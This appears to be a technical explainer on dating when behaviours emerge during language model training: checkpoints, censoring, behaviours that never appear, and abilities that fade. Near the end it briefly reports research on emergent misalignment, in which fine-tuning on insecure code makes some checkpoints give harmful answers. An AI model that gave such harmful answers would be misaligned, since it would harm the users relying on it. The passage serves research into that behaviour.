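# Studying when a behaviour emerges in training: behaviours absent at the end, and the choice of checkpoints

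## What an emergence study measures

An emergence study measures when a particular behaviour first appears during a language model's training. The behaviour might be copying a repeated phrase, adding three-digit numbers, or preferring a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Training keeps overwriting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so researchers cannot find this moment from the finished model alone. They give the same test to a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular points in training, and look for the first one that passes.

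At each training step, the model predicts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a batch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Any point in training therefore has both a step number and a cumulative token count. The public models in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), built for this kind of research, trained on 2,097,152 tokens at every step, so step 1,000 falls at about 2.1 billion tokens and the last step, 143,000, at about 300 billion. Other projects use other batch sizes, so readers need to convert steps to tokens to compare runs across projects.

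### An example: induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), is an early study of this kind. It examined attention heads, the components of a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns by a simple form of copying. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, then at the next "Mrs" the head attends to that earlier "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. This takes two heads in different layers, so a model with only one layer cannot do it. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses that information to find the token that came after the previous "Mrs".

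Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by showing each model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. To count as an induction head, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current one the first time ("prefix matching") and make the model more likely to output that token ("copying"). Because the tokens were random, a head could not score well just by favouring plausible next words.

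They measured snapshots from 34 transformers, with one training run per model. The small models, of one to six layers, had 200 snapshots each, one every 50 steps. The larger ones, up to 13 billion parameters, had only 14 or 15, mostly at step numbers that doubled each time. For every snapshot, the team scored the heads for prefix matching and the model for in-context learning, meaning how much better it predicts late in a text than early on. They calculated the in-context learning score as the difference in loss (prediction error, in nats) between the 50th token and the 500th.

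That difference stayed below 0.15 nats for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training loss, which otherwise fell along a smooth convex curve. One-layer models did not show any of these changes.

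Two curves that jump together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. They changed the architecture so that a single layer could do what an induction head does. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. Removing induction heads from small models at test time also sharply reduced their in-context learning. The team did not remove induction heads from the largest models, so the evidence for those is mostly correlational.

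The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is probably specific to Anthropic's training set-up, and the jump will come at different points in other set-ups. Apart from a few runs on a second dataset, models with the same training data saw the same examples in the same order, so their similar timing does not come from independent runs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports the same kind of jump in five Pythia suites, all at about 2.1 billion tokens, and links the timing to their shared batch and context settings.

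### The learning curve and the onset

A plot of test score against training step is a learning curve. Let s(t) be the score of the model at step t, and let c be the threshold, the score at which researchers count the behaviour as present. The onset T is the first step at which the score reaches the threshold:

T = min { t : s(t) ≥ c }

Researchers see s(t) only at the steps they test, t_0 < t_1 < … < t_K, where t_K is normally the last checkpoint of the run. Suppose t_k is the first tested step with a score of at least c, and k is not zero. Then T is no later than t_k, and it is later than t_{k−1} unless the score reached c and fell back between two earlier tests. Without such an earlier rise, researchers can only narrow T to the interval t_{k−1} < T ≤ t_k, a situation statisticians call interval censoring.

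For Pythia, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* measures how much a model gains from having already seen a random sequence once. The gain was 0.022 nats at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint, step 1,000. T therefore lies after step 512 and no later than step 1,000, whether c is one nat or five.

Some studies turn the interval into a single number. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a capability as present when the model's most likely next token is the correct one. It reports the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passes and the one before it. Where Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, that midpoint can differ from the true onset by up to 500 steps, or about a billion tokens.

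When a score rises gradually, the measured onset depends largely on the choice of threshold, c. *How2Everything* (2026) tracks OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on a benchmark of how-to instructions. The score was 0.06 at step 20,000, 0.56 at step 100,000, 0.96 at step 760,000 and 1.59 at the end of pretraining, around step 1.9 million. The onset is at or before step 100,000 if c is 0.5, but after step 760,000 if c is 1.

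### Stages of training and elicitation

The biggest change in OLMo-2 1B came after that curve ended. Its score rose from 1.59 to 6.39 during midtraining, a shorter stage that follows pretraining on broad text and uses selected data.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages of a newer family of open models. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining added 100 billion, with data chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion taught the models to handle long documents. In post-training, the models learned from demonstrations, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from rewards on tasks such as mathematics problems. It helps to record the stage along with the step, because midtraining was under 2% of the length of pretraining, and a behaviour that emerges during midtraining will look very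 late on a token axis even if it emerged soon after the new data was introduced.

A score also depends on elicitation, which is how researchers bring the behaviour out. A model fresh from pretraining may ignore a plain question but answer it correctly when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Fine-tuning is a stronger method. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, briefly fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the same demonstrations and then tested them. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the score rose from 35.83% at the end of general pretraining to 74.12% at the end of midtraining.

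That curve shows what each checkpoint can do after some extra teaching, and its onset may differ from the onset under direct testing. The developers also point out that the last checkpoint got three passes over the demonstrations while the earlier ones got two, so some of the final rise may come from the extra pass. In the notation above, s(t) always means the score under one fixed method of elicitation. If the method changes during the run, the curve mixes changes in the model with changes in the test.

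### Emergence over time and emergence over scale

"Emergence" also has another meaning in this field. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their curves have training compute or number of parameters on the horizontal axis, and each point is a separate model. For example, on a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute. The score jumped at about 2·10²² arithmetic operations of training, which corresponds to the 13-billion-parameter model.

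An emergence study over training time tests many checkpoints from one run, so any difference between two neighbouring checkpoints must come from the training between them. Models on a scale curve can differ in much more than size. Wei and colleagues also warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data may lower it. From here on, "emergence" means emergence over training time unless scale is mentioned.

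Researchers in both literatures dispute whether the jumps are real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, that sudden jumps over scale come from all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match, while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six of their tasks improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. The same objection applies to learning curves, but it does not explain every jump. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how models acquire grammar during training, and the abrupt changes they found were still there when they switched to continuous metrics.

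The two kinds of emergence may also be connected. Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random initialisations of each size, on a task that required copying from earlier in the prompt. The larger models learned it earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones had not learned it when training stopped. The checkpoints show that the sizes differ partly in when they learn the task, whereas a comparison of only the finished models would show an ability that appears with scale. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) puts both kinds of emergence on one axis by defining a model's scale as its pretraining loss, so intermediate checkpoints of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters all become points on the same plot.

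### What the date of an onset is for

Knowing when a behaviour emerged is useful mainly because it narrows the search for a cause, which may lie in the training data. All Pythia models in a given suite were trained on the same text in the same order, and researchers can reconstruct what text came before any checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to score better on questions whose key terms appeared more often in the data. This correlation was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent in smaller models throughout training.

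The date a behaviour emerges does not identify which data caused it, because anything the model was trained on before T could have contributed and the effect may have built up slowly. Testing whether particular data caused the behaviour requires changing that data and training again. Biderman and colleagues did this for gender bias by replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones over the last 7% or 21% of training, and measured bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted.

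Onsets can also help link a behaviour to an internal mechanism. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, and found that some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words. Afterwards, accuracy on difficult points of grammar began to rise sharply. They dated each event by the sharpest upward bend in its curve, not by a threshold c. The order suggests that the behaviour depends on this attention pattern, but order alone is weak evidence. They found stronger evidence when they penalised this kind of attention throughout training and the more complex grammatical abilities did not develop.

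Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. Such an experiment is possible only once the onset is known to lie between two consecutive checkpoints.

For developers, the stage may matter more than the exact step. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to test nine checkpoints from five stages of pretraining and find out which of the behaviours a coding agent needs improve during pretraining. If a behaviour, wanted or not, first appears in a stage with its own data mix, that mix is an obvious thing to vary next. Olsson and colleagues raised the possibility that dangerous behaviour could appear as abruptly as induction heads do, which would give developers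 who test rarely little warning.

All of this assumes that the behaviour has an onset. The quickest way to check is to test the final checkpoint first. Sometimes the behaviour is absent there (s(t_K) < c), which leaves the question of what, if anything, researchers can still learn about when it emerged.

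## Why a behaviour that never appears has no onset to date

If a behaviour never appears in a training run, the run has no onset to find, however many checkpoints researchers test. In their June 2026 study of Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues therefore tested the last checkpoint of each run first and searched for an onset only in the runs that passed. Some runs learned the task while others of the same size and length did not, so the study shows fairly directly what researchers lose when the behaviour is missing.

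### Which Pythia models learn to copy

The study has ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

In the main task, the prompt contains a string of numbers followed by the same string with its last number missing, and the model has to supply that number. In the paper's example the first copy ends in 9, the second breaks off after 8, and the right answer is 9. Let p_t(y | x) be the probability that the model at step t gives to token y after prompt x, and let y* be the right token. Copying counts as having emerged in a run if

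argmax_y p_{t_K}(y | x) = y*

which means that the final checkpoint rates the right token above every other. A model that gives 30% to the right number and 31% to a wrong one fails.

For a run that passes, the onset is the smallest t at which the same condition holds. The team found it by binary search, which needs few tests but works only if a model never returns to a wrong answer after its first right one. They state this assumption and report that it held.

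All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned to copy, as did all ten at 410 million. At the smaller sizes, some runs reached step 143,000 without learning to copy, and the paper's plot shows a grey cross for each of them in place of an onset.

The team repeated the analysis on three more tasks:

- In-context repetition: completing a word that appeared earlier in the prompt, such as "atten" with "tion". Even small models learned this early in training.
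- Pattern completion: giving the next entry in a numbered list. Larger models learned it sooner.
- Indirect object identification: working out which of two named people, John or Mary, a sentence is about to mention. Baherwani and colleagues note that most seeds often lack this ability even at the size of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

One run can therefore have an onset for copying and none for indirect object identification. Whether a run has an onset can also depend on the prompt. The main analysis uses a single prompt per task because onsets differ between prompts of the same task. An appendix reports results for several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, including only the seeds that get all of them right. All ten seeds passed on the original prompt but only seven remain, so three must have failed on at least one of the others.

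Training loss cannot replace the test. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion article to the paper, points out that Pythia runs of the same size end with similar training loss but very different abilities.

### Why the search has nothing to find

A behaviour's onset is the first training step at which the model passes the test for it. In the notation introduced earlier, this is T, the smallest t for which s(t) ≥ c. If the score stays below c for the whole run, no step meets that condition, so T is undefined.

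Adding checkpoints narrows the gap between the last failure and the first pass in a run that acquires the behaviour, but in a run that never does, it only adds more failures. Some definitions of onset still give a date for such a run. If onset is defined as the step at which a run reaches half of its own best score, even a curve of pure noise has one. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* rules out these relative thresholds because they had failed twice in its own experiments. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that they make the order of emergence less consistent across models.

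Without an onset, researchers also cannot compare the model just before the change with the model just after it. Baherwani and colleagues relied on this comparison in their patching experiment. They took the first checkpoint that passed (the "post-emergence" model) and the checkpoint before it (the "pre-emergence" model), and asked which differences between the two explained the new ability.

The output of an attention head is a product, SV. The matrix S holds the attention scores, which set how much each position takes from each earlier position, and V holds the content that it takes. The experiment went as follows:

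1. Run the prompt through the post-emergence model and save the score matrix of one head, S′.
2. Run the same prompt through the pre-emergence model, with S′V in place of SV for that head. V and all the other weights stay as they were.
3. Record how much the probability of the right token rises.
4. Repeat for every head, and discard those whose attention to the first token of the prompt increased from every position. Heads often drift towards the first token during training, and the team wanted patterns that they could interpret.
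5. Patch the 16 heads with the largest effect together.

In the 410-million-parameter run that the companion article describes, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose quickly to about 0.6. Patching recovered most of that rise, and patching just two heads recovered much of it. One attended to the previous token and the other had learned a copying pattern. For indirect object identification, one of the heads put significant weight on "John" before the onset and most of its weight on "Mary" afterwards. The model could evidently do most of the remaining computation before the behaviour emerged, and Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend was the bottleneck.

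The procedure depends on S′, which comes from a checkpoint that can do the task. A small Pythia model that never learned to copy has no such checkpoint. Researchers could still compare its weights at steps 70,000 and 71,000, but they couldn't tell which differences mattered for copying. They could try to take S′ from another seed that learned to copy, but they would first have to work out which heads in the two models correspond.

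On artificial tasks, researchers can sometimes supply the missing attention pattern themselves. Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on cellular automata, rows of cells in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, so the correct attention pattern is known in advance. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the team biased the attention scores towards the correct pattern during training, the models began to learn after about 100 steps. This is good evidence that the missing pattern had been holding the models back, but it does not give the failed runs an onset date, because the biased run is a new run with its own onset. Natural language has no single correct attention pattern, which is why the Pythia experiment needed a successful checkpoint.

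### Left, interval and right censoring

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, has terms for times that are only partly known. Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, distinguish three kinds of censoring and note that the true time is unknown in all of them. For a training run, they look like this:

| Kind of censoring | Test results | What researchers know about T |
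|---|---|---|
| Left | The first checkpoint tested already passes | T ≤ t_0 |
| Interval | One checkpoint fails and the next passes | t_{k−1} < T ≤ t_k |
| Right | Every checkpoint fails | T > t_K |

The last two rows assume that the behaviour did not come and go between tests.

*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) gives medical examples of three kinds of censoring. A patient whose first test for a disease is positive caught it at some earlier, unknown time (left censoring). A patient who tests negative and later positive caught it between the two tests (interval censoring). If a coma patient has not woken by the last check-up, doctors know only that the patient will wake later, if at all (right censoring).

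All three occur in training runs. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial tasks of varying difficulty. The models had already solved the easiest tasks by about step 25, the earliest point the testing schedule could detect, so Dong reports those times only as upper bounds. Pythia's checkpoint at step 0 makes left censoring easy to avoid, but many projects publish no checkpoints that early. Every successful run in the copying study is interval-censored, usually to within 1,000 steps. The runs with grey crosses are right-censored at step 143,000, provided none of them learned to copy and later lost the ability.

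In standard notation, each case has an event time T and a censoring time C, which is when observation stops. Researchers record Y = min(T, C) and an indicator Δ that equals 1 if the event came first and 0 if observation stopped first. For a Pythia run that never copies, the record is Y = 143,000 and Δ = 0. Without the indicator, 143,000 looks like a very late onset. A similar misreading is possible in the cellular automata experiments, where some curves of "steps before learning begins" flatten out at 10,000 only because training ended at that step.

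A behaviour may never appear, whereas the coma example suggests an event that will come if doctors wait long enough. Chen describes "cure models", which allow for a share of cases that will never have the event, such as released prisoners who never reoffend. A single run gives the same record, Y = t_K and Δ = 0, whether the model was one step away from the behaviour or could never have learned it.

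### What the bound depends on

A run without the behaviour therefore shows only that T is greater than t_K, and only for a particular test, model, dataset and training budget. The result depends heavily on the test, since the three 410-million-parameter seeds passed one copying prompt and failed another. It also depends heavily on the model, since small and large Pythia models gave different results.

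The effects of data and training length are harder to separate. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained new 160-million-parameter models with the Pythia recipe, but on a different dataset, C4, because the original was no longer available. They first trained some of the models on artificial data to see whether this would speed up later learning. After 5,000 steps on C4, none of the models could copy. The team suspects the change of dataset, but these runs were also less than 4% as long as the original Pythia runs, in which all ten seeds of this size learned to copy. The absence of copying alone does not show whether the dataset or the shorter training was responsible.

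### Uses for a run without the behaviour

The lower bound is enough for some comparisons. If one run learns to copy at step 20,000 and another has not learned by step 143,000, the second is slower, even though its onset has no date. Leaving such runs out would make copying look quicker to learn than it is. The lower bound is not enough to rank two runs that both end without the behaviour, or to tell whether a run that stopped at step 5,000 without learning to copy would have learned before step 20,000.

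Runs without the behaviour also make good controls, especially when researchers know why the behaviour is missing. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* sorts these runs into three groups: runs that would show the behaviour with a larger budget, runs that have learned another structure that blocks it, and runs that the experimenter designed so that it could not form. The paper uses the designed runs to test an early-warning sign for copying, the growth of a previous-token head, which is the first of the two heads in the induction mechanism described earlier. This head is a precursor, meaning a structure that forms before a behaviour and that the behaviour depends on.

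The experiment used 45 transformers with one or two layers, trained on an artificial language. Thirty were ordinary two-layer runs, and all learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Ten more saw the same language without any repeated passages, so copying did not help them. The last five had only one layer and could not form the copying mechanism. The precursor crossed its threshold in all 30 ordinary runs, before the onset of copying, and in none of the 15 controls.

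At that point the previous-token head looked like a reliable precursor to copying. A second experiment changed the language so that knowing the previous token was useful in itself. The precursor then appeared in all ten control runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, but copying never followed. These false alarms could be detected only in the controls, because in a run that does learn to copy, an early rise in the precursor looks like a correct warning. The false alarms disappeared when a warning also required an early improvement in copying at the same test as the precursor.

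A Pythia seed that happens to fail to learn the task is a weaker control than these because nobody knows why it failed. It might have been about to learn the task, in which case a warning sign in that run would have been correct.

Researchers can also look for precursors at checkpoints where the behaviour is absent. In OLMo-2, the previous-token score was 0.22 at one billion tokens, above the threshold of 0.10. At that checkpoint, the model was no better at predicting a sequence it had already seen (−0.14 nats). By the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion tokens, it could copy. This later result justifies calling the head a precursor. If OLMo-2 had never learned to copy, the same score could have come from a head that formed for another purpose, as in the altered language.

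### More training might or might not help

A run in which the behaviour never appears has no onset to date or explain. Researchers can still ask why the behaviour is missing, but to answer that they need a second run in which they change something and the behaviour appears. Dong did this by continuing to train a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on ordinary text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. None of the 12 runs in which these passages made up 26% of the mix or less formed induction heads, but four of the five runs at 28% did. The comparison shows that the share of repeated passages was a cause of the difference.

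We cannot tell from a failed run alone whether the model needed more training or would never have learned. In one set of experiments on artificial tasks, Dong doubled the training budget and reran every group that contained unfinished runs, and between 92% and 100% of the runs then succeeded. In another set, where the target task made up only 0.5% of the training data, some seeds learned it within 3,800 to 6,900 steps, others took between 83,000 and 159,000, and one had still not learned it after 200,000. If Dong had stopped at step 80,000, that last seed and the one that took 83,000 steps would both have been recorded as not having learned the task.

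Elsewhere, extra tokens made no difference. With repeated passages at 20% of the mix, the model formed no induction heads at any of four batch sizes, although the largest gave it eight times as many tokens as the smallest. Adding the right data later did not always work either. A fresh copy of the 70-million-parameter model formed induction heads about 500 steps after a switch to a suitable mix, but a copy first trained on plain text for 3,600 steps formed none in the 4,400 steps after the same switch. Resetting only the attention weights to their earlier values restored the ability to learn in all five runs, compared with none of five without the reset.

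Even these failures are established only for the length of the runs. Dong expects much longer runs below the 26% level to show brief, unstable appearances of the mechanism, which the original runs were too short to reveal. Both Dong's paper and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* are preprints by single independent authors, and most of their controlled experiments use very small models. They are good evidence that a failed run can have either outcome if training continues, but poor evidence of how often each occurs in large models. For a single run, it is safe to say only that the behaviour did not appear within t_K steps under the conditions tested.

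### Absent at the end, or absent throughout

The argument so far concerns a behaviour that is absent at every checkpoint, but the final-checkpoint test covers only the last one. If s(t_K) < c, the score may never have reached c, in which case there is no onset, or it may have reached c earlier and then fallen back. In the second case, there is an onset before t_K, which researchers will miss if they test only the final checkpoint.

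We can therefore conclude that a behaviour absent at the end had no onset only if we assume that a model keeps the behaviour once it has it. Baherwani and colleagues needed this assumption for their binary search, and skipping the runs that fail at the end relies on it too. A seed that learned to copy at step 30,000 and lost the ability by step 143,000 would get the same grey cross as one that never learned.

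The premise may well be safe for copying a string of numbers, but not in general. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads during training. Their score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, so an earlier checkpoint would pass a test with a threshold of 0.5 and the one at 67 billion tokens would fail.

Testing checkpoints throughout a run gives much stronger evidence that a behaviour never appeared than testing only the final one, which leaves the rest of the run unexamined. Dong followed a task in which Pythia models had to work out a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. The 160-million-parameter model learned it at around step 12,400 and the 410-million-parameter model at around step 3,900, while the 70-million-parameter model's curve stayed flat through the last checkpoint, at step 143,000. It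 is reasonable to conclude that the 70-million-parameter model had no onset within the run, although the tests would have missed a skill that appeared and disappeared between two neighbouring checkpoints.

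## Behaviours that appear during training and are gone by the end

If a behaviour is gone by the last checkpoint, researchers can date when it first appears, when its score peaks and when the model loses it.

### In-context learning that fades

The best-known case is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that some small transformers gained this ability and then lost it while their training loss was still falling. Researchers had generally assumed that this would not happen.

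They used Omniglot, a collection of images of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 images of each. A training sequence consisted of eight labelled images and then a ninth, whose label the model had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels, which Singh and colleagues call in-weights learning. Both methods give the right answer, which means that accuracy on the training data cannot show which one a model is using. Two further tests separate them:

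- The in-context test shows four images of each of two characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random for each sequence. Memorised labels are useless here, and the model has to read the labels from the prompt. Guessing gives 50%.
- The in-weights test keeps the labels from training, but no image in the prompt shows the same character as the last one. The model has nothing to copy and must rely on memory. With 1,600 characters, guessing gives 1 in 1,600.

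In a 12-layer model, accuracy on the in-context test rose and then declined until the ability was gone, while accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. Training loss fell throughout, and the model got every training sequence right, so a developer who watched only the training curves would not have noticed the decline in in-context accuracy.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues had trained models in the same set-up in 2022 but didn't see in-context learning decline, because they stopped at step 500,000, before it peaked. Their data on the loss of the ability are therefore right-censored at that step. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Testing only the final checkpoint would have found in-context learning in the short run but not in the long one.

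Singh and colleagues saw the rise and fall at every depth they tried, and when they replaced the images with token embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models. Training on more characters made the peak higher and the decline slower. When some characters were much more common than others, as words are in ordinary text, the peak came much later. With a very strong skew, in-context learning never appeared. The final-checkpoint test would give the same result for such a model as for one that had learned the ability and lost it.

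L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, stopped the decline for as long as the team trained the models, unless the penalty was too strong. None of these models was a large language model. Singh and colleagues suggest that the skew and variety of natural language may delay the decline, which could explain why nobody had reported it in large models.

### Why the ability appears at all

The 2023 paper suggested that the two methods might compete for capacity in the model. That would explain why in-context learning fades, but not why it appears. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, investigated this in a two-layer model small enough to analyse in detail. Each training sequence had two labelled images and a query.

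The model's final strategy relied only partly on memory. It used memory to pick out the correct label, but needed that label to be somewhere in the prompt. To test which strategy the model was using, the team swapped the two labels in the prompt. A model that follows the prompt's labelling gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. The share of swapped answers peaked early and later fell to zero. In between, from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the model had both strategies.

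The two strategies also share part of their mechanism. In-context learning used the two-layer induction mechanism described earlier. During the switch, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position, while the second layer hardly changed. The team checked this by putting the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. After an initial plateau, every modified checkpoint scored almost the same as the original.

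This sharing helps in-context learning to form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new model got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when the team gave it the second layer from a finished ordinary run. Once a model had fully formed the memory-based strategy, in-context learning did not appear even when the training data allowed it. The team concludes that in-context learning appears because it reduces the training loss, lies close to the path towards the final strategy and forms faster than that strategy.

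A small mathematical model reproduces the same rise and fall. It learns four vectors a, b, c and d by gradient descent on the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

where the starred vectors are the correct values. Here a, b and c together stand for in-context learning, and d, b and c for the final strategy, so b and c play the part of the shared second layer. The product ⊗ means that a strategy works only when all its parts are right. A positive μ leaves some error even when in-context learning is perfect, and the last term penalises having both a and d. Because d has 160 dimensions and a only 20, a is quicker to learn. In simulation, a comes close to its correct value and then shrinks to zero as d catches up.

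If μ is zero, the faster strategy should remain dominant. The team reasoned that in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different images of the same character. When they made the matching image identical to the query, in-context learning appeared and persisted in both the two-layer model and a 12-layer model like those of 2023. This intervention is the best evidence for their account, although in-context learning had only partly faded by the end of the ordinary 12-layer run used for comparison.

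A related theory is based on the amount of data. In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare a predictor that memorises with one that copies labels from the prompt. After N examples of the same input, the best memorising predictor has an excess error of about (C − 1)/2 · log N / N, where C is the number of possible labels. This error shrinks towards zero as N grows, but irrelevant labels in the prompt set a minimum error for copying. Copying can therefore be better at first and worse later. They also found that in-context learning lasted in some cases where both methods could do equally well, so it does not always fade.

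Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorise certain data, and its in-context learning weakened. This result provides little evidence about whether the same thing happens in ordinary pretraining. The effect also occurs with data other than labelled images. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studies transformers that fit a line to examples in the prompt, and describes a general solution, similar to ridge regression (a statistical method), that later gives way to memorisation.

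### Early peaks in a small language model

In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) looked for short-lived abilities in an 11.5-million-parameter model, which they trained on simple stories using five seeds. On most of their tests of word associations, abilities emerged at reproducible times and seemed to last. On three of the eight tests of sentence structure, scores peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell in every seed.

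Whether such a fall counts as a loss depends on the threshold c, as two possible choices show:

| Test | Peak score | Final score | Below c at the end, if c = 70%? | Below c at the end, if c = 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Modal continuation | 87% | 66% | Yes | No |
| Adjective order | 89% | 64% | Yes | No |

With the lower threshold, two of the three would pass the final-checkpoint test, and a researcher who tested only that checkpoint would not know that the model had once been much better at them. The peaks also came early, and checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would include at most two from the period when they occurred.

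Li and Sreedhar trained two more seeds to find out what had changed in the end-of-sentence case. They compared the peak and final checkpoints of each run by patching activations, and traced the fall to the first three blocks of the model. The effect was 38.3 percentage points in one seed and 23.3 in the other, where the statistical evidence was weaker (z = 1.83). Removing heads one at a time identified a single important head in each seed, but it was a different head each time. Some of these heads hurt one ability while helping another, which suggests that training had repurposed them rather than simply damaged them. Li and Sreedhar present these results as a source of hypotheses from one small model, and the results don't show how common such peaks are in larger models.

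### Abilities that come and go in large models

In much larger models, an ability can disappear and return. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and of Apertus, another open family, at 8 and 70 billion. Their test prompts contain a pattern that leads to a wrong answer if continued. In one test, the model sees 32 subtraction and addition problems whose correct answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on. The correct answer to the next problem breaks the sequence, so the model can either continue the count or solve the problem.

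On this test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. If pretraining had ended at 2.19 trillion tokens, a test of the final checkpoint would have shown no sign of an ability that the model had displayed 20 billion tokens earlier.

Similar swings appeared in other tests. In one, the prompt gave about 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the 32-billion-parameter model identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that needed a further step, such as the name of his doctor, moved between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. The test had only five questions per historical figure, so this result is less certain than the arithmetic result. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed near 0% on a letter-counting test throughout pretraining,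 with no sign of the ability emerging.

The swings also affected what models learned from fine-tuning. Training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to successive checkpoints and found that it made some more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely. Anyone who fine-tunes checkpoints to find out when this behaviour emerges could therefore get different results from two neighbouring checkpoints.

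### Ordinary explanations for the swings

A fall from 81% to 0% and back looks like a measurement error, so it needs checking. Chance in the choice of test items is easy to rule out as the cause, because the arithmetic test had 494 items and a score of 81% therefore has a standard error of only about 1.8 percentage points. Wen and colleagues also averaged over four random draws of the examples in the prompt.

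A damaged checkpoint or a general fault in the testing would have affected other tests as well. The team found that scores on ten common datasets, including topic classification, mathematics problems and general knowledge, were stable across pretraining, while scores on the tests that set a pattern against the answer were not. They left out midtraining and training on long documents. In the period they studied, the data came in random order from one mix, so a planned change of data cannot be the cause of the instability.

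The swings remained when the team replaced the all-or-nothing score with the probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one, so the cut-off between right and wrong did not cause them. That cut-off is also a suspected cause of sudden jumps as models get larger. Correct answers written in the wrong format are also unlikely to explain the swings, because most of the tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers. A steady drift in log-probabilities could still produce a quick change in probabilities, so the underlying change may be less sudden than it appears.

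The team then tested whether the swings between checkpoints came from weights fluctuating from one training step to the next. They took a checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, restored its optimiser state and trained it for one more step on random pretraining documents. The probabilities hardly moved, even with a small batch and a very high learning rate. Step-to-step fluctuation therefore does not explain the swings, though a slower drift over the many steps between two saved checkpoints still could.

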